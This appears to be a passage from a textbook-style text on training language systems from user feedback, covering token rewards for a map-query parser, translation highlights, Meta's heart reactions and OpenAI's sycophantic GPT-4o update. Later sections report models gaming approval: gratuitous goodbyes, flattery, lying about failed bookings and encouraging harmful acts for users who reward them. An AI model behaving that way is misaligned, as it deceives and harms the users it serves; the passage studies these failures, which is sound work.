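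At eBay, search queries supplied rewards for single words. A more direct approach is to ask users which part of an output is wrong.

### Turning a database query into statements

Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, tried this with a neural parser that turns English questions into queries for OpenStreetMap, a geographical database that volunteers maintain. The volunteers describe places with tags, each with a key and a value, such as "tourism: hotel".

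Most users cannot read such a query, and often they cannot judge the answer either. For example, the database listed 951 hotels in Paris, too many for a user to check by counting. Lawrence and Riezler therefore wrote a program that converts each query into a short list of statements, which the user marks as right or wrong. The eight types of statement include the town, the kind of place and the compass direction. For the question "how many towns north of Heidelberg", one list gave the direction as "South", which users can easily see is wrong.

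Staniek and Riezler (2021) used a similar form in *Error-Aware Interactive Semantic Parsing of OpenStreetMap* and published a complete example. The question was "closest Off License from Lyon". An off-licence is a British shop that sells alcohol to take away. The next table shows the user's marks and the rewards they would produce under Lawrence and Riezler's scheme. It leaves out tokens that only structure the query.

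| Statement | User's mark | Tokens in the query | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point: Lyon | right | `name`, `Lyon` | 1 |
| Kind of place: "shop: wine" | wrong | `shop`, `wine` | 0 |
| Type of question: where | right | `latlong` | 1 |
| Proximity: near | right | `around` | 1 |
| Restriction: closest only | right | `topx`, `1` | 1 |

With one reward for the whole query, this record would count as a failure and the parser would learn nothing from the four correct statements. With a reward $\delta_{t,j}$ for the $j$-th token of the $t$-th query, training maximises

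$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j}\delta_{t,j}\,\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_{t,j}\mid\mathbf{x}_t,\tilde y_{t,1},\dots,\tilde y_{t,j-1})$$

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so each token can have its own reward. Lawrence and Riezler's second paper on the experiment, *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* (2018), explains that tokens with positive feedback are encouraged and the others ignored. In the example, the parser learns how to express "closest" and "near Lyon". It does not learn to avoid "wine", and the marks alone do not identify the right tag. Staniek and Riezler's form also included the question "Did you mean wine or alcohol?", and the user answered "alcohol". The key `shop` was correct, but it loses its reward because the statement covers the whole tag.

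If the user marks every statement as right, all the rewards are 1 and the objective becomes ordinary supervised training on the logged query. The method thus extends bandit-to-supervised conversion, which uses only fully correct outputs, by also using the correct parts of other outputs.

### One-step-late reweighting

Lawrence and Riezler also wanted to keep the parser from copying its log by using self-normalisation, which divides by the sum of the new system's probabilities for all logged outputs. But neural networks learn in small batches, here of 80 records, and each update changes all of these probabilities. Recalculating the sum after every batch would have added about five and a half hours to each pass through the log.

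Dividing by the sum within the batch takes little compute, but each output is then weighed against only the few others in its batch. If the batch has a single record, the same probability appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. The objective then equals the reward whatever the model does, so the model can't learn from it.

One-step-late reweighting keeps the sum over the whole log but calculates it with an earlier version of the model, whose parameters are $\theta'$:

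$$\hat V_{\text{OSL}}(\pi_\theta) = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\delta_t\,\pi_\theta(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_t\mid\mathbf{x}_t)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\pi_{\theta'}(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_u\mid\mathbf{x}_u)}$$

The numerator covers a batch of $m$ records and changes with every update. The denominator covers all $n$ records and is recalculated about four times per pass, staying fixed in between. For token rewards, the numerator becomes the weighted sum of log probabilities given above.

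According to Lawrence and Riezler, this retains all the desired properties of reweighting, although they concede that it loses the formal justification. But it also appears to lose the penalty for making bad translations more probable. For example, the log might contain "The castle is old", with a reward of 0.9, and "The castle is stuck", with a reward of 0.1. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5, raising the probability of the bad translation to 1 lowers the fully reweighted objective from 0.50 to 0.37. With the denominator fixed at its old value of 0.5, the same change raises the objective from 0.50 to 0.55. Training therefore still encourages every output with a positive reward, and the division only changes the size of the steps. This did no harm in the parser experiment, where the rewards were 0 or 1 and a reward of 0 has no effect, but it could matter with star ratings.

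### Results with human and simulated marks

The starting parser learned from 2,000 questions paired with correct queries. It then parsed 1,000 new questions. The researchers discarded five invalid queries, and nine recruited users filled in forms for the other 995. Each query went to only one user, as it would in a real log. A form took 16.4 seconds on average, and 728 took less than 10 seconds. For 531 queries, the user marked every statement as right.

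For a larger test, the parser processed 22,765 questions, and a program marked its queries by comparing them with the correct ones. A token received a reward of 1 only if the correct query had the same token in the same position, so one extra token near the beginning could shift all the later tokens out of position and lose their rewards.

The next table gives F1 scores on 2,000 test questions, averaged over three training runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions that the parser answers correctly and the percentage of its answers that are correct.

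| Training | Human feedback (995 queries) | Simulated feedback (22,765 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parser | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Bandit-to-supervised conversion | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Propensity matching, one reward per query | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Same, one-step-late reweighting | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Token rewards | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Token rewards, one-step-late reweighting | 58.44 | 64.41 |

The combination in the last row was significantly better than both the starting parser and bandit-to-supervised conversion in both experiments. The text of both papers gives its gain from simulated feedback as 7.45 points, but their tables show 6.96. A parser trained on 15,000 additional correct queries scored 79.17 on test questions from the same collection, so the simulated marks produced about a third of that parser's improvement over the starting parser.

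Token rewards amount to supervised training on the correct parts of queries, so comparing them with bandit-to-supervised conversion shows how much the partly correct queries added. These queries added 0.63 points with simulated feedback, which was significant, and 0.32 points with human feedback, which was not. The evidence for Lawrence and Riezler's claim that token rewards are essential therefore comes mainly from the simulation.

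The benefit of one-step-late reweighting seems to come from changing the step size during training. When the researchers calculated the denominator only once, the parser scored 63.82, almost the same as without division. Recalculating it four times per pass raised the score to the 64.41 in the table.

Most of the repaired queries had contained a wrong tag. For a question about the closest florist in Manchester, for instance, the starting parser chose "landuse: retail" and the trained one chose "shop: florist". Marks on the wrong tag could not have taught the parser the right one, so it must have learned the right tag from other questions or made better use of its earlier training.

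The two experiments differ in both the amount of feedback and its source, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the users' mistakes. Users accepted 53% of the queries completely, while only 46% of the queries in the larger log matched the reference query exactly. Users may have overlooked errors, but the reference queries were also inconsistent. Staniek and Riezler found that the collection translates "off license" as either "shop: wine" or "shop: alcohol", so a user could be right to accept a query that the program rejected.

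The test questions were also easier than real ones. A program generated most of the collection from templates, and Staniek and Riezler found near-duplicates in the training and test data, such as "cinema in Nantes" and "cinemas in Paris". In *NLMaps Web*, Will (2021) tested a parser trained on this collection with questions people had made up themselves. It produced exactly the right query for only 5.2% of them.

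Will's web interface lets people correct a query as well as mark it wrong, as Lawrence and Riezler had suggested. Twelve paid annotators used it to produce 3,773 questions with correct queries. Further training on part of these data raised the accuracy of an improved parser from 28.9% to 58.8%. Will did not test how much accuracy would have risen with marks alone.

### Highlighting the correct part of a translation

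Translation errors can be harder to locate than a wrong tag, because a sentence has many good translations. Petrushkov and colleagues at eBay proposed asking users to highlight a correct part of the translation. Their objective is the same as the parser's, with a weight of 1 for highlighted words and 0 for the rest.

The researchers had no human feedback of this kind, so they simulated it. A program compared each translation with a hidden reference and highlighted the longest run of words the two shared. The researchers adapted systems trained on other kinds of text to 800,000 German sentences, using news for the test, and to 1.5 million English sentences from online shopping.

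| Feedback on the system's own translations | German to English, BLEU | English to Spanish, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| None, all words count equally | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| One judgement per sentence (best version) | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| All words that occur in the reference | 32.2 | 37.9 |
| Longest run shared with the reference | 32.3 | 38.8 |

The second row is a control in which the Spanish system trained on its own translations without any feedback. This alone improved it by 2.9 BLEU, almost half of the total gain of 6.1. Highlighted words added the other 3.2 BLEU, whereas a single judgement per sentence added only 0.6 over the control. In this simulation, feedback on specific words therefore helped much more than a judgement of the whole sentence.

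One example shows how correct parts of some translations can help fix others. The original system translated "Die Krise ist vorüber" (The crisis is over) as "The crisis is above all". The training data contained nine sentences in which "vorüber" meant "over", and the system had translated three of them correctly. Highlighting rewarded "is over" in those three, which was possible only because the system had already produced it there. The retrained system then translated the crisis sentence correctly.

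Missing highlights did little damage. When the simulated users did not highlight a quarter of the correct words, the Spanish score stayed at 38.9, and when they missed half, it fell to 38.1. Wrong highlights were more harmful. With 10% of the selected words wrong, the score was also 38.1, and with 50% wrong it fell to 35.6, the same as without feedback. An interface should therefore encourage users to highlight only words they are sure of.

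These simulated users gave unrealistically informative feedback, since their highlights revealed the exact wording of a professional translation. A real user would also accept other correct wordings, so their feedback would reveal less about the reference translation used to compute BLEU.

### Marking errors instead of correcting them

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, collected error marks from ten people, most of them translation students, on German translations of English TED talks. The participants clicked on the wrong words in some sentences and rewrote others. For a third set, they could choose either method.

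Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it and required 42 more clicks and keystrokes. The paper's conclusion mentions "several orders of magnitude" less effort for marking, which these measurements do not support. When participants could choose, they marked 61.9% of the sentences, but 60% of participants said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting.

One reason may be that marks cannot express everything. Participants could not mark a missing word, such as "ordinarily" in one translation, or indicate a better word order. When correcting translations, however, people changed more than necessary. They left only 3 sentences unedited, compared with 273 left unmarked when marking. Someone who had to replace the wrong adjective in "Es war ein dicker Wald" (It was a thick forest) also reworded the beginning of the sentence, which was fine.

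Participants agreed less about marks than about corrections. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.201 for marks and 0.542 for corrections, and participants' agreement with their own earlier work was 0.522 for marks and 0.820 for corrections. These figures compare only the share of words that people marked or changed in each sentence, not which words they chose. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) measured agreement among three professional translators in both ways, and alpha was 0.306 for the share of marked words and 0.466 for the individual words. This suggests that people agree more about where the errors are than about how bad a sentence is, although the comparison uses only 43 sentences.

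Kreutzer and colleagues then trained the translation system on about 1,000 sentences of each kind. Translation error rate is lower for better translations.

| Training data | BLEU | Translation error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 58.6 |
| All corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 57.9 |
| Marks, wrong words ignored (weights 0 and 1) | 24.4 | 57.5 |
| Marks, wrong words penalised (weights −0.5 and 0.5) | 24.6 | 57.4 |
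| Random marks | 24.1 | 58.1 |
| Marks reduced to one weight per sentence | 24.5 | 57.6 |

On these two measures, training on marks worked as well as training on corrections of about as many sentences, and better than training on a fifth of those corrections, which would have taken a similar effort to the marks. Penalising wrong words helped slightly, which suggests that the parser experiment lost some information by giving wrong tokens a reward of 0. In a small human evaluation, raters preferred the new translation to the old one in 43.0% of cases after training on marks and 49.1% after training on corrections. They considered it worse in 36.4% and 34.7% of cases respectively, so neither method improved the system much.

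When the researchers replaced the marks with a single weight for each sentence (last row of the table), BLEU fell by only 0.1, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing which words were wrong. It may not have depended on the participants' judgement either, because the eBay simulation shows that a system can improve considerably simply by training on its own translations of the right kind of text. Kreutzer and colleagues did not report a control for this, and their random marks do not serve as one, because random rewards and penalties largely cancel out.

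Knowing which parts of a translation are right or wrong may matter more with more data. Any particular error recurs only a few times in a thousand sentences, whereas the eBay simulation had more than a million sentences in which a correct phrase could recur.

### What marking costs and where it helps

Marks are most useful for outputs that are long, mostly correct and wrong in a few identifiable places. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment without human raters. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a language model to avoid offensive text, using an automatic toxicity score as the reward. One score for the whole text lowered toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130. Scoring how much each sentence added to toxicity lowered it to 0.081, with less loss of fluency. Both versions used the same scoring program, so the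 improvement came from rewarding each sentence separately.

For people, the extra effort depends on how carefully they have to read anyway. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare two long chatbot answers and highlight the good and bad passages. Comparing alone took 419 seconds, and doing both took 455 seconds, 9% more. The annotators rarely highlighted exactly the same passages, but this need not mean that they disagreed, since they weren't asked to find every fault.

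CH-Wang and colleagues had the language model rewrite the criticised passages and then trained it to prefer the new version, rather than turning the highlights into token rewards. In a human evaluation, the resulting model scored 1634 on a chess-style rating scale, against 1465 for a model trained on the annotators' comparisons. Unlike the map parser's marks, rewriting produces an alternative that was not in the log, but the quality of that alternative is limited by the model that writes it.

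Marks can also improve an output without retraining. Berger and colleagues put the translators' marks into the prompt and asked a language model to correct its translation. The small model Llama 13B changed 14.8% of the marked words, twice as many as when it had to find the errors itself. The larger GPT-3.5 changed 76.7% without the marks and 78.4% with them, so stronger models may need the marks less.

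Some translation researchers have replaced the human marks with automatic predictions, which brings back the risk of reward hacking. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) describes human marks as too expensive to collect on a large scale, and takes token rewards from a metric that predicts where the errors are and how serious they are.

CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that people who ask a chatbot a question could highlight passages in the answer instead of clicking thumbs up or down. It is still unclear how much effort this would take for ordinary users. Everyone who gave feedback in these studies had agreed to do so as a participant or annotator, so the measured times do not show how many users of a product would mark anything.

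## Chat assistants: heart reactions at Meta and thumbs ratings at OpenAI

Most users of a chat assistant don't rate its answers, but Meta and OpenAI have trained assistants on the reactions of the few who do.

### One heart per thousand messages

Users of Meta's AI assistant can press and hold an answer to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one. They wanted to train on these reactions because paid annotators follow the company's guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities.

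They chose hearts over thumbs after checking which reactions were associated with retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after the first day. The analysis controlled for how much people had used the assistant on that first day. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

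This correlation doesn't show that hearts make people stay, because people who like the assistant probably give more hearts and also come back more often. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference for such a rare reaction. If the share refers to all messages, raising it from 0.10% to 0.13% would improve the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, even if the effect were causal.

### Unmarked answers as negative examples

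Han and colleagues trained a reward estimator, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict whether an answer would get a heart. It learned from a million examples, each with the recent conversation, the answer and a label $s_i$, which was 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart. Training minimised

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s_i\log\hat p_i + (1-s_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\big]$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability of a heart. The researchers raised the share of hearts to 10% of the examples so that the model would see enough of them. This makes the predicted probabilities too high but should largely preserve their order.

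A label of 0 may mean that the answer annoyed the user, or that it delighted a user who never gives hearts. If people give hearts only to answers they like, the model in effect estimates a product:

$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{user likes the answer}) \times P(\text{heart} \mid \text{user likes the answer})$$

Suppose 90% of users like a correct answer about train times, and one in 2,000 of those users gives it a heart. Only 60% like a warm goodbye, but one in 100 of those gives it a heart. The heart rates among all users are then 0.045% for the answer and 0.6% for the goodbye, so we would expect the estimator to score the goodbye about 13 times as high, even though fewer users like it.

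Treating unmarked answers as negative would not harm the ranking if the second factor, how likely users are to react at all, were the same for every answer. At Meta it probably was not, because hearts were concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing, and often came at the end. Correcting for this requires estimating that likelihood, which some work on conversation logs attempts to do.

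On later conversations, the estimator distinguished hearted from unmarked messages fairly well, scoring the hearted one higher in 85% of random pairs. But the two messages in a pair usually come from different conversations, so the estimator can succeed by detecting a friendly chat. For training, it has to identify the better of two answers to the same message.

Han and colleagues tested this ability with a public collection of paired comparisons. They kept one answer from each pair and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they had rejected it. An estimator trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs, which is encouraging for operators whose users rate one output at a time. However, a 0 in this experiment meant that annotators had preferred the other answer, so the result does not justify treating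 a missing reaction as a rejection.

The heart estimator was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### Training on predicted hearts

Meta's method needs no propensities because it uses the logged answers only to train the estimator, which can learn from unweighted records, as Yuan's model did. The assistant in training, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, writes four answers to a real user's message. The estimator scores them, and the assistant learns from the highest-scoring one.

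However, the method relies completely on the estimator to score answers unlike those in the log. Training also searches for answers with high predicted scores, and Strehl and colleagues had found that such a search picks out overestimates. Han and colleagues limited this risk with a penalty that kept the assistant close to its starting point.

They combined hearts with two rewards learned from annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. Each reward had its own set of user messages, so the safety set, for example, could consist mainly of attempts to provoke harmful answers.

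### Predicted and live hearts

The researchers first checked the estimator on ten versions of the assistant that Meta had not trained on hearts. They averaged its predictions over each version's answers to the same 10,000 messages. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions when real users tried the versions. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is high. Errors on single answers tend to cancel in such averages, as they do with BLEU.

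They then trained three versions with different weights on hearts and randomly assigned each user to one of them. Each version answered at least a million messages.

| Weight on hearts | Change in live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | False refusals | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
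| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

These heart rates correspond to about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts per million messages. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, while one user may give many hearts. The smaller gain could therefore be due to chance, but the larger one is very unlikely to be.

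The paper's introduction says the 28% gain was achieved "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the table does not support this. The version with 28% more hearts had the lowest helpfulness score, and both versions trained on hearts broke safety rules more often than the baseline. Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, in which only differences matter. Under that model, the 0.25 difference between the baseline and the version with 28% more hearts means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the version with the smaller weight.

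Part of the safety problem is that the estimator gives low scores to proper refusals, since users rarely respond positively to them. Removing unsafe examples from the estimator's training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate. False refusals, where the assistant rejects a harmless request, did not increase.

### "Bye! Sending Love!"

People often gave a heart as they left, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the largest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye for no reason. In one published conversation, the user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

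Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only for the larger weight, but the share of answers containing "bye" nearly tripled even with the smaller one. They suggest, but did not test, rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would allow a goodbye where the user expects one.

The estimator had found a real pattern in the log, and the live test confirmed that users gave more hearts, but this does not show that the assistant served them better. The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the heart rate rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The paper reports no effect on retention, although the link with retention was a main reason for choosing hearts.

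### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

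OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Meta's weights show how this can happen. When hearts had a weight of 0.3, the weight on helpfulness was still 0.7, but its share of the total fell from 70% to 54%. OpenAI did not publish its weights.

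An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation, which is that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Both explanations are plausible, but neither post compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the problem the thumbs caused. Among other changes, the update altered how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

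OpenAI's tests before the release had generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied on thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much they used the product. If a model learns to win approval, more approval in a trial shows that the training worked, but not whether the answers deserved that approval. Meta's live test has the same limitation.

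OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to give more weight to expert testers. Problems with a model's behaviour could now block its release even if users liked the model. The company planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight but did not explain how it would measure this. It also did not say that it would stop training on thumbs ratings.

Later models seem to be less sycophantic. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article of October 2026, OpenAI found sycophantic answers in 14.5% of targeted tests with GPT-4o and in fewer than 6% with its successor GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These figures do not show whether a change in how OpenAI used thumbs ratings contributed.

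### Models trained to win approval

A few months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulations that training on user approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started from a small Llama 3 model that its developer had trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model held conversations and learned from those that its users rated especially high or low. The method needs only single answers labelled good or bad, like those in a log of thumbs ratings.

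| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a failed booking | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky step | A user who took the step and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

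In the therapy conversations, the researchers also tried a mixed population in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful support. The model learned to recognise these users from their character descriptions and gave them harmful support, while still giving the others proper advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this, because so few of them received the harmful replies.

Such targeting is a particular risk of user feedback because a user's messages may show what that user likes to hear, whereas a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer.

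Two remedies worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on public safety tests. In the booking task, using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

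The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call the setup for risky advice unrealistic. The experiments therefore show only that a model can learn through training to find and exploit users who reward such answers, if such users exist, and not how many real users would do so.

Real users may also approve of an answer whose harm appears only later. *Position* (2026), which calls for optimising language models for people's well-being, describes reports of users who became caught up in delusions. Some had said they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, but the assistant kept confirming their interpretation.

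### When stronger training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic. They assume that training maximises the reward $r$ with a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The ideal result is

$$\pi_\beta(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})\,e^{\beta r(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})}}{\sum_{\mathbf{y}'}\pi_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{y}'\mid\mathbf{x})\,e^{\beta r(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}')}}$$

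where a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. If a user has stated a false belief, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user.

This can happen even if corrections have a higher average reward. Suppose the original model corrects the user 80% of the time, always with a reward of 0.5, and agrees the other 20% of the time. One in ten of the agreeing answers is charming enough to get a reward of 3, and the rest get 0, so the average reward for agreeing is 0.3.

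| Strength of optimisation $\beta$ | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that agree | 20% | 19.7% | 31% | 79% |

With the same reward, weak optimisation makes the model slightly less sycophantic, while strong optimisation makes it much more sycophantic. Picking the highest-reward answer from several has a similar effect. Agreement falls to 8% with 4 answers to choose from, but rises to 73% with 64. A trial at a low reward weight therefore cannot guarantee that a higher weight is safe.

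In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, learned rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. Their mechanism can only amplify answers the original model already gives, and researchers disagree about how sycophantic models are before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an early study that found sycophancy in models without preference training, and a replication that did not find it in OpenAI's models. Some studies found more sycophancy in larger models, while a comparison of 17 models found that size strengthened their resistance.

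### Meta's later use of reactions

In March 2026, Meta researchers advised against training directly on predicted reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried predicting hearts, thumbs and whether the user would continue the conversation, and found several biases that a model could exploit:

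- **Late reactions:** Users seldom reward a clarifying question but may reward the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- **Goodbyes:** Thumbs up often come at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- **Type of conversation:** The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, for example, romantic role-playing and image generation. A predictor can score well by recognising the type.
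- **Earlier messages:** The predictor pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already was before the latest answer.

At Meta, the main reward now comes from trained annotators. Predicted user reactions have a smaller role, helping to choose which of several generated answers to add to the training data. These reactions no longer include hearts, because only thumbs up and continuing the conversation proved reliable enough. Continuing seems to have the opposite bias to hearts, since it would favour an answer that keeps people talking even when they would be better off leaving.

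Annotators' preferences did not prevent over-optimisation either. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% of those on conversations from internal testing. When Meta released this version, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

Meta judged the eight versions it deployed after the public launch by how much people used them in seven-day trials. Like heart reactions, usage does not measure whether people benefit. Training on conversations with the latest model, rather than with earlier ones, increased use per active user by 10.6%.

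## Conversation logs: reading feedback from copying, follow-up messages and silence

Users leave most of a chat assistant's answers unrated, but they also copy answers, complain about them, ask for changes or leave without replying. Learning from this behaviour involves two selection effects, because the deployed system selects which answer to show and the user then chooses whether to react. An operator can log the probability that the system would show a given answer, but nobody knows how likely a given user was to react.

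### A copy requires both liking and acting

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use copying as their main example and split it into the same two factors as the hearts at Meta: the user has to like the answer and also be inclined to act. Let $\ell$ be the probability that a user likes an answer and $a$ the probability that the user is inclined to copy it. If the two are independent for a given question and answer, then

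$$P(\text{copy}) = \ell \cdot a$$

Suppose users like 60% of answers, copy 10% of the ones they like, and copy none of the others. Of every 100 answers, they copy 6 and like 54 of the 94 they don't copy. An operator who labels every uncopied answer as bad therefore mislabels more than half of them.

As with hearts, the ranking gets worse when some kinds of answer attract more reactions than others. For example, people paste code into other programs but mostly read advice. Suppose half the answers are code and half are advice, and users like 60% of each. They copy 18% of the code they like but only 2% of the advice they like. The overall copy rate is still 6%, with 10.8% for code and 1.2% for advice.

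A reward estimator trained to predict copying would therefore score code nine times as high as advice. If someone asked how to tidy a spreadsheet, an assistant trained on this estimator would tend to write a script even when a short explanation would be more useful.

The bias has a simple form. Let $\hat p$ be the estimator's prediction for an answer. If the true likes were known, training would minimise $-\ell\log\hat p-(1-\ell)\log(1-\hat p)$ on average. Using copies as labels replaces $\ell$ with $\ell a$, which adds the term

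$$\ell\,(1-a)\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

The factor $\ell(1-a)$ is the share of answers that users like but do not copy, here 49% for code and 59% for advice. Minimising the extra term lowers predictions until they reach $\ell a$ instead of $\ell$.

### Estimating how many silent users were satisfied

If the operator knew $a$, it could divide each copy by it, as IPS does with the system's propensities. This would give 10.8 / 0.18 = 60% for code and 1.2 / 0.02 = 60% for advice. Since $a$ is unknown, Wang and colleagues train two small networks on top of a frozen language model, one to estimate $\ell$ and one to estimate $a$. A copied answer counts as liked. An uncopied answer counts as partly liked, with the weight

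$$\hat s = \frac{\hat\ell\,(1-\hat a)}{1-\hat\ell\,\hat a}$$

This weight is the currently estimated probability that the user liked the answer despite not copying it. In the example, the correct weight for uncopied code is 0.55. The average label for all code answers, copied or not, is then 0.108 + 0.892 × 0.55 = 0.60, the true share of likes. The method trains the second network with a similar weight and alternates between recalculating the weights and updating both networks.

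Wang and colleagues prove that this objective is unbiased if the weights are correct. But correct weights require correct values of $\ell$ and $a$, which the method has to estimate, and the copy records depend only on their product. If the networks estimated that users liked 12% of code answers and were inclined to copy 90%, they would also predict a copy rate of 10.8%. The weight for uncopied code would then be 0.013 and the average label would be 12%, matching the estimate, so nothing in training would correct it.

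As in the "Sie" and "du" example, two different situations produce the same log. The two networks also have the same form and use the same features, so the objective does not determine which one measures liking. An operator could add outside information by asking a random sample of users whether they liked an answer, although not all would reply.

The method also assumes that a copy always signals approval, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation because users may click by mistake.

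### Results with simulated copying

The experiments used only simulated copy records. Wang and colleagues took three public collections of rated answers, divided the answers into good and bad, and simulated which of the good ones users copied. They then measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that an estimator explains.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
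| Uncopied answers count as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| IPS | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best earlier method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| New method | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating silence as disapproval, and earlier methods for incomplete or noisy labels also avoid this mistake. The benefit is largest when users rarely copy. On UltraFeedback, the new method's lead over the naive one was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of good answers and 0.10 when they copied 90%.

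The researchers also used the estimators to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle harmful requests. On one safety test, a judge model rated 92.6% of its answers as safe, compared with 83.8% after training with the naive estimator and 90.6% with the best earlier method.

However, the simulated chance of acting depended only on whether an answer was good, not on what kind of answer it was. The simulation therefore left out the difference between code and advice that motivates the method. The results are good evidence that silence should not count as rejection, but they provide little evidence on whether the method can correct for kinds of answer that people rarely copy.

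### Finding feedback in follow-up messages

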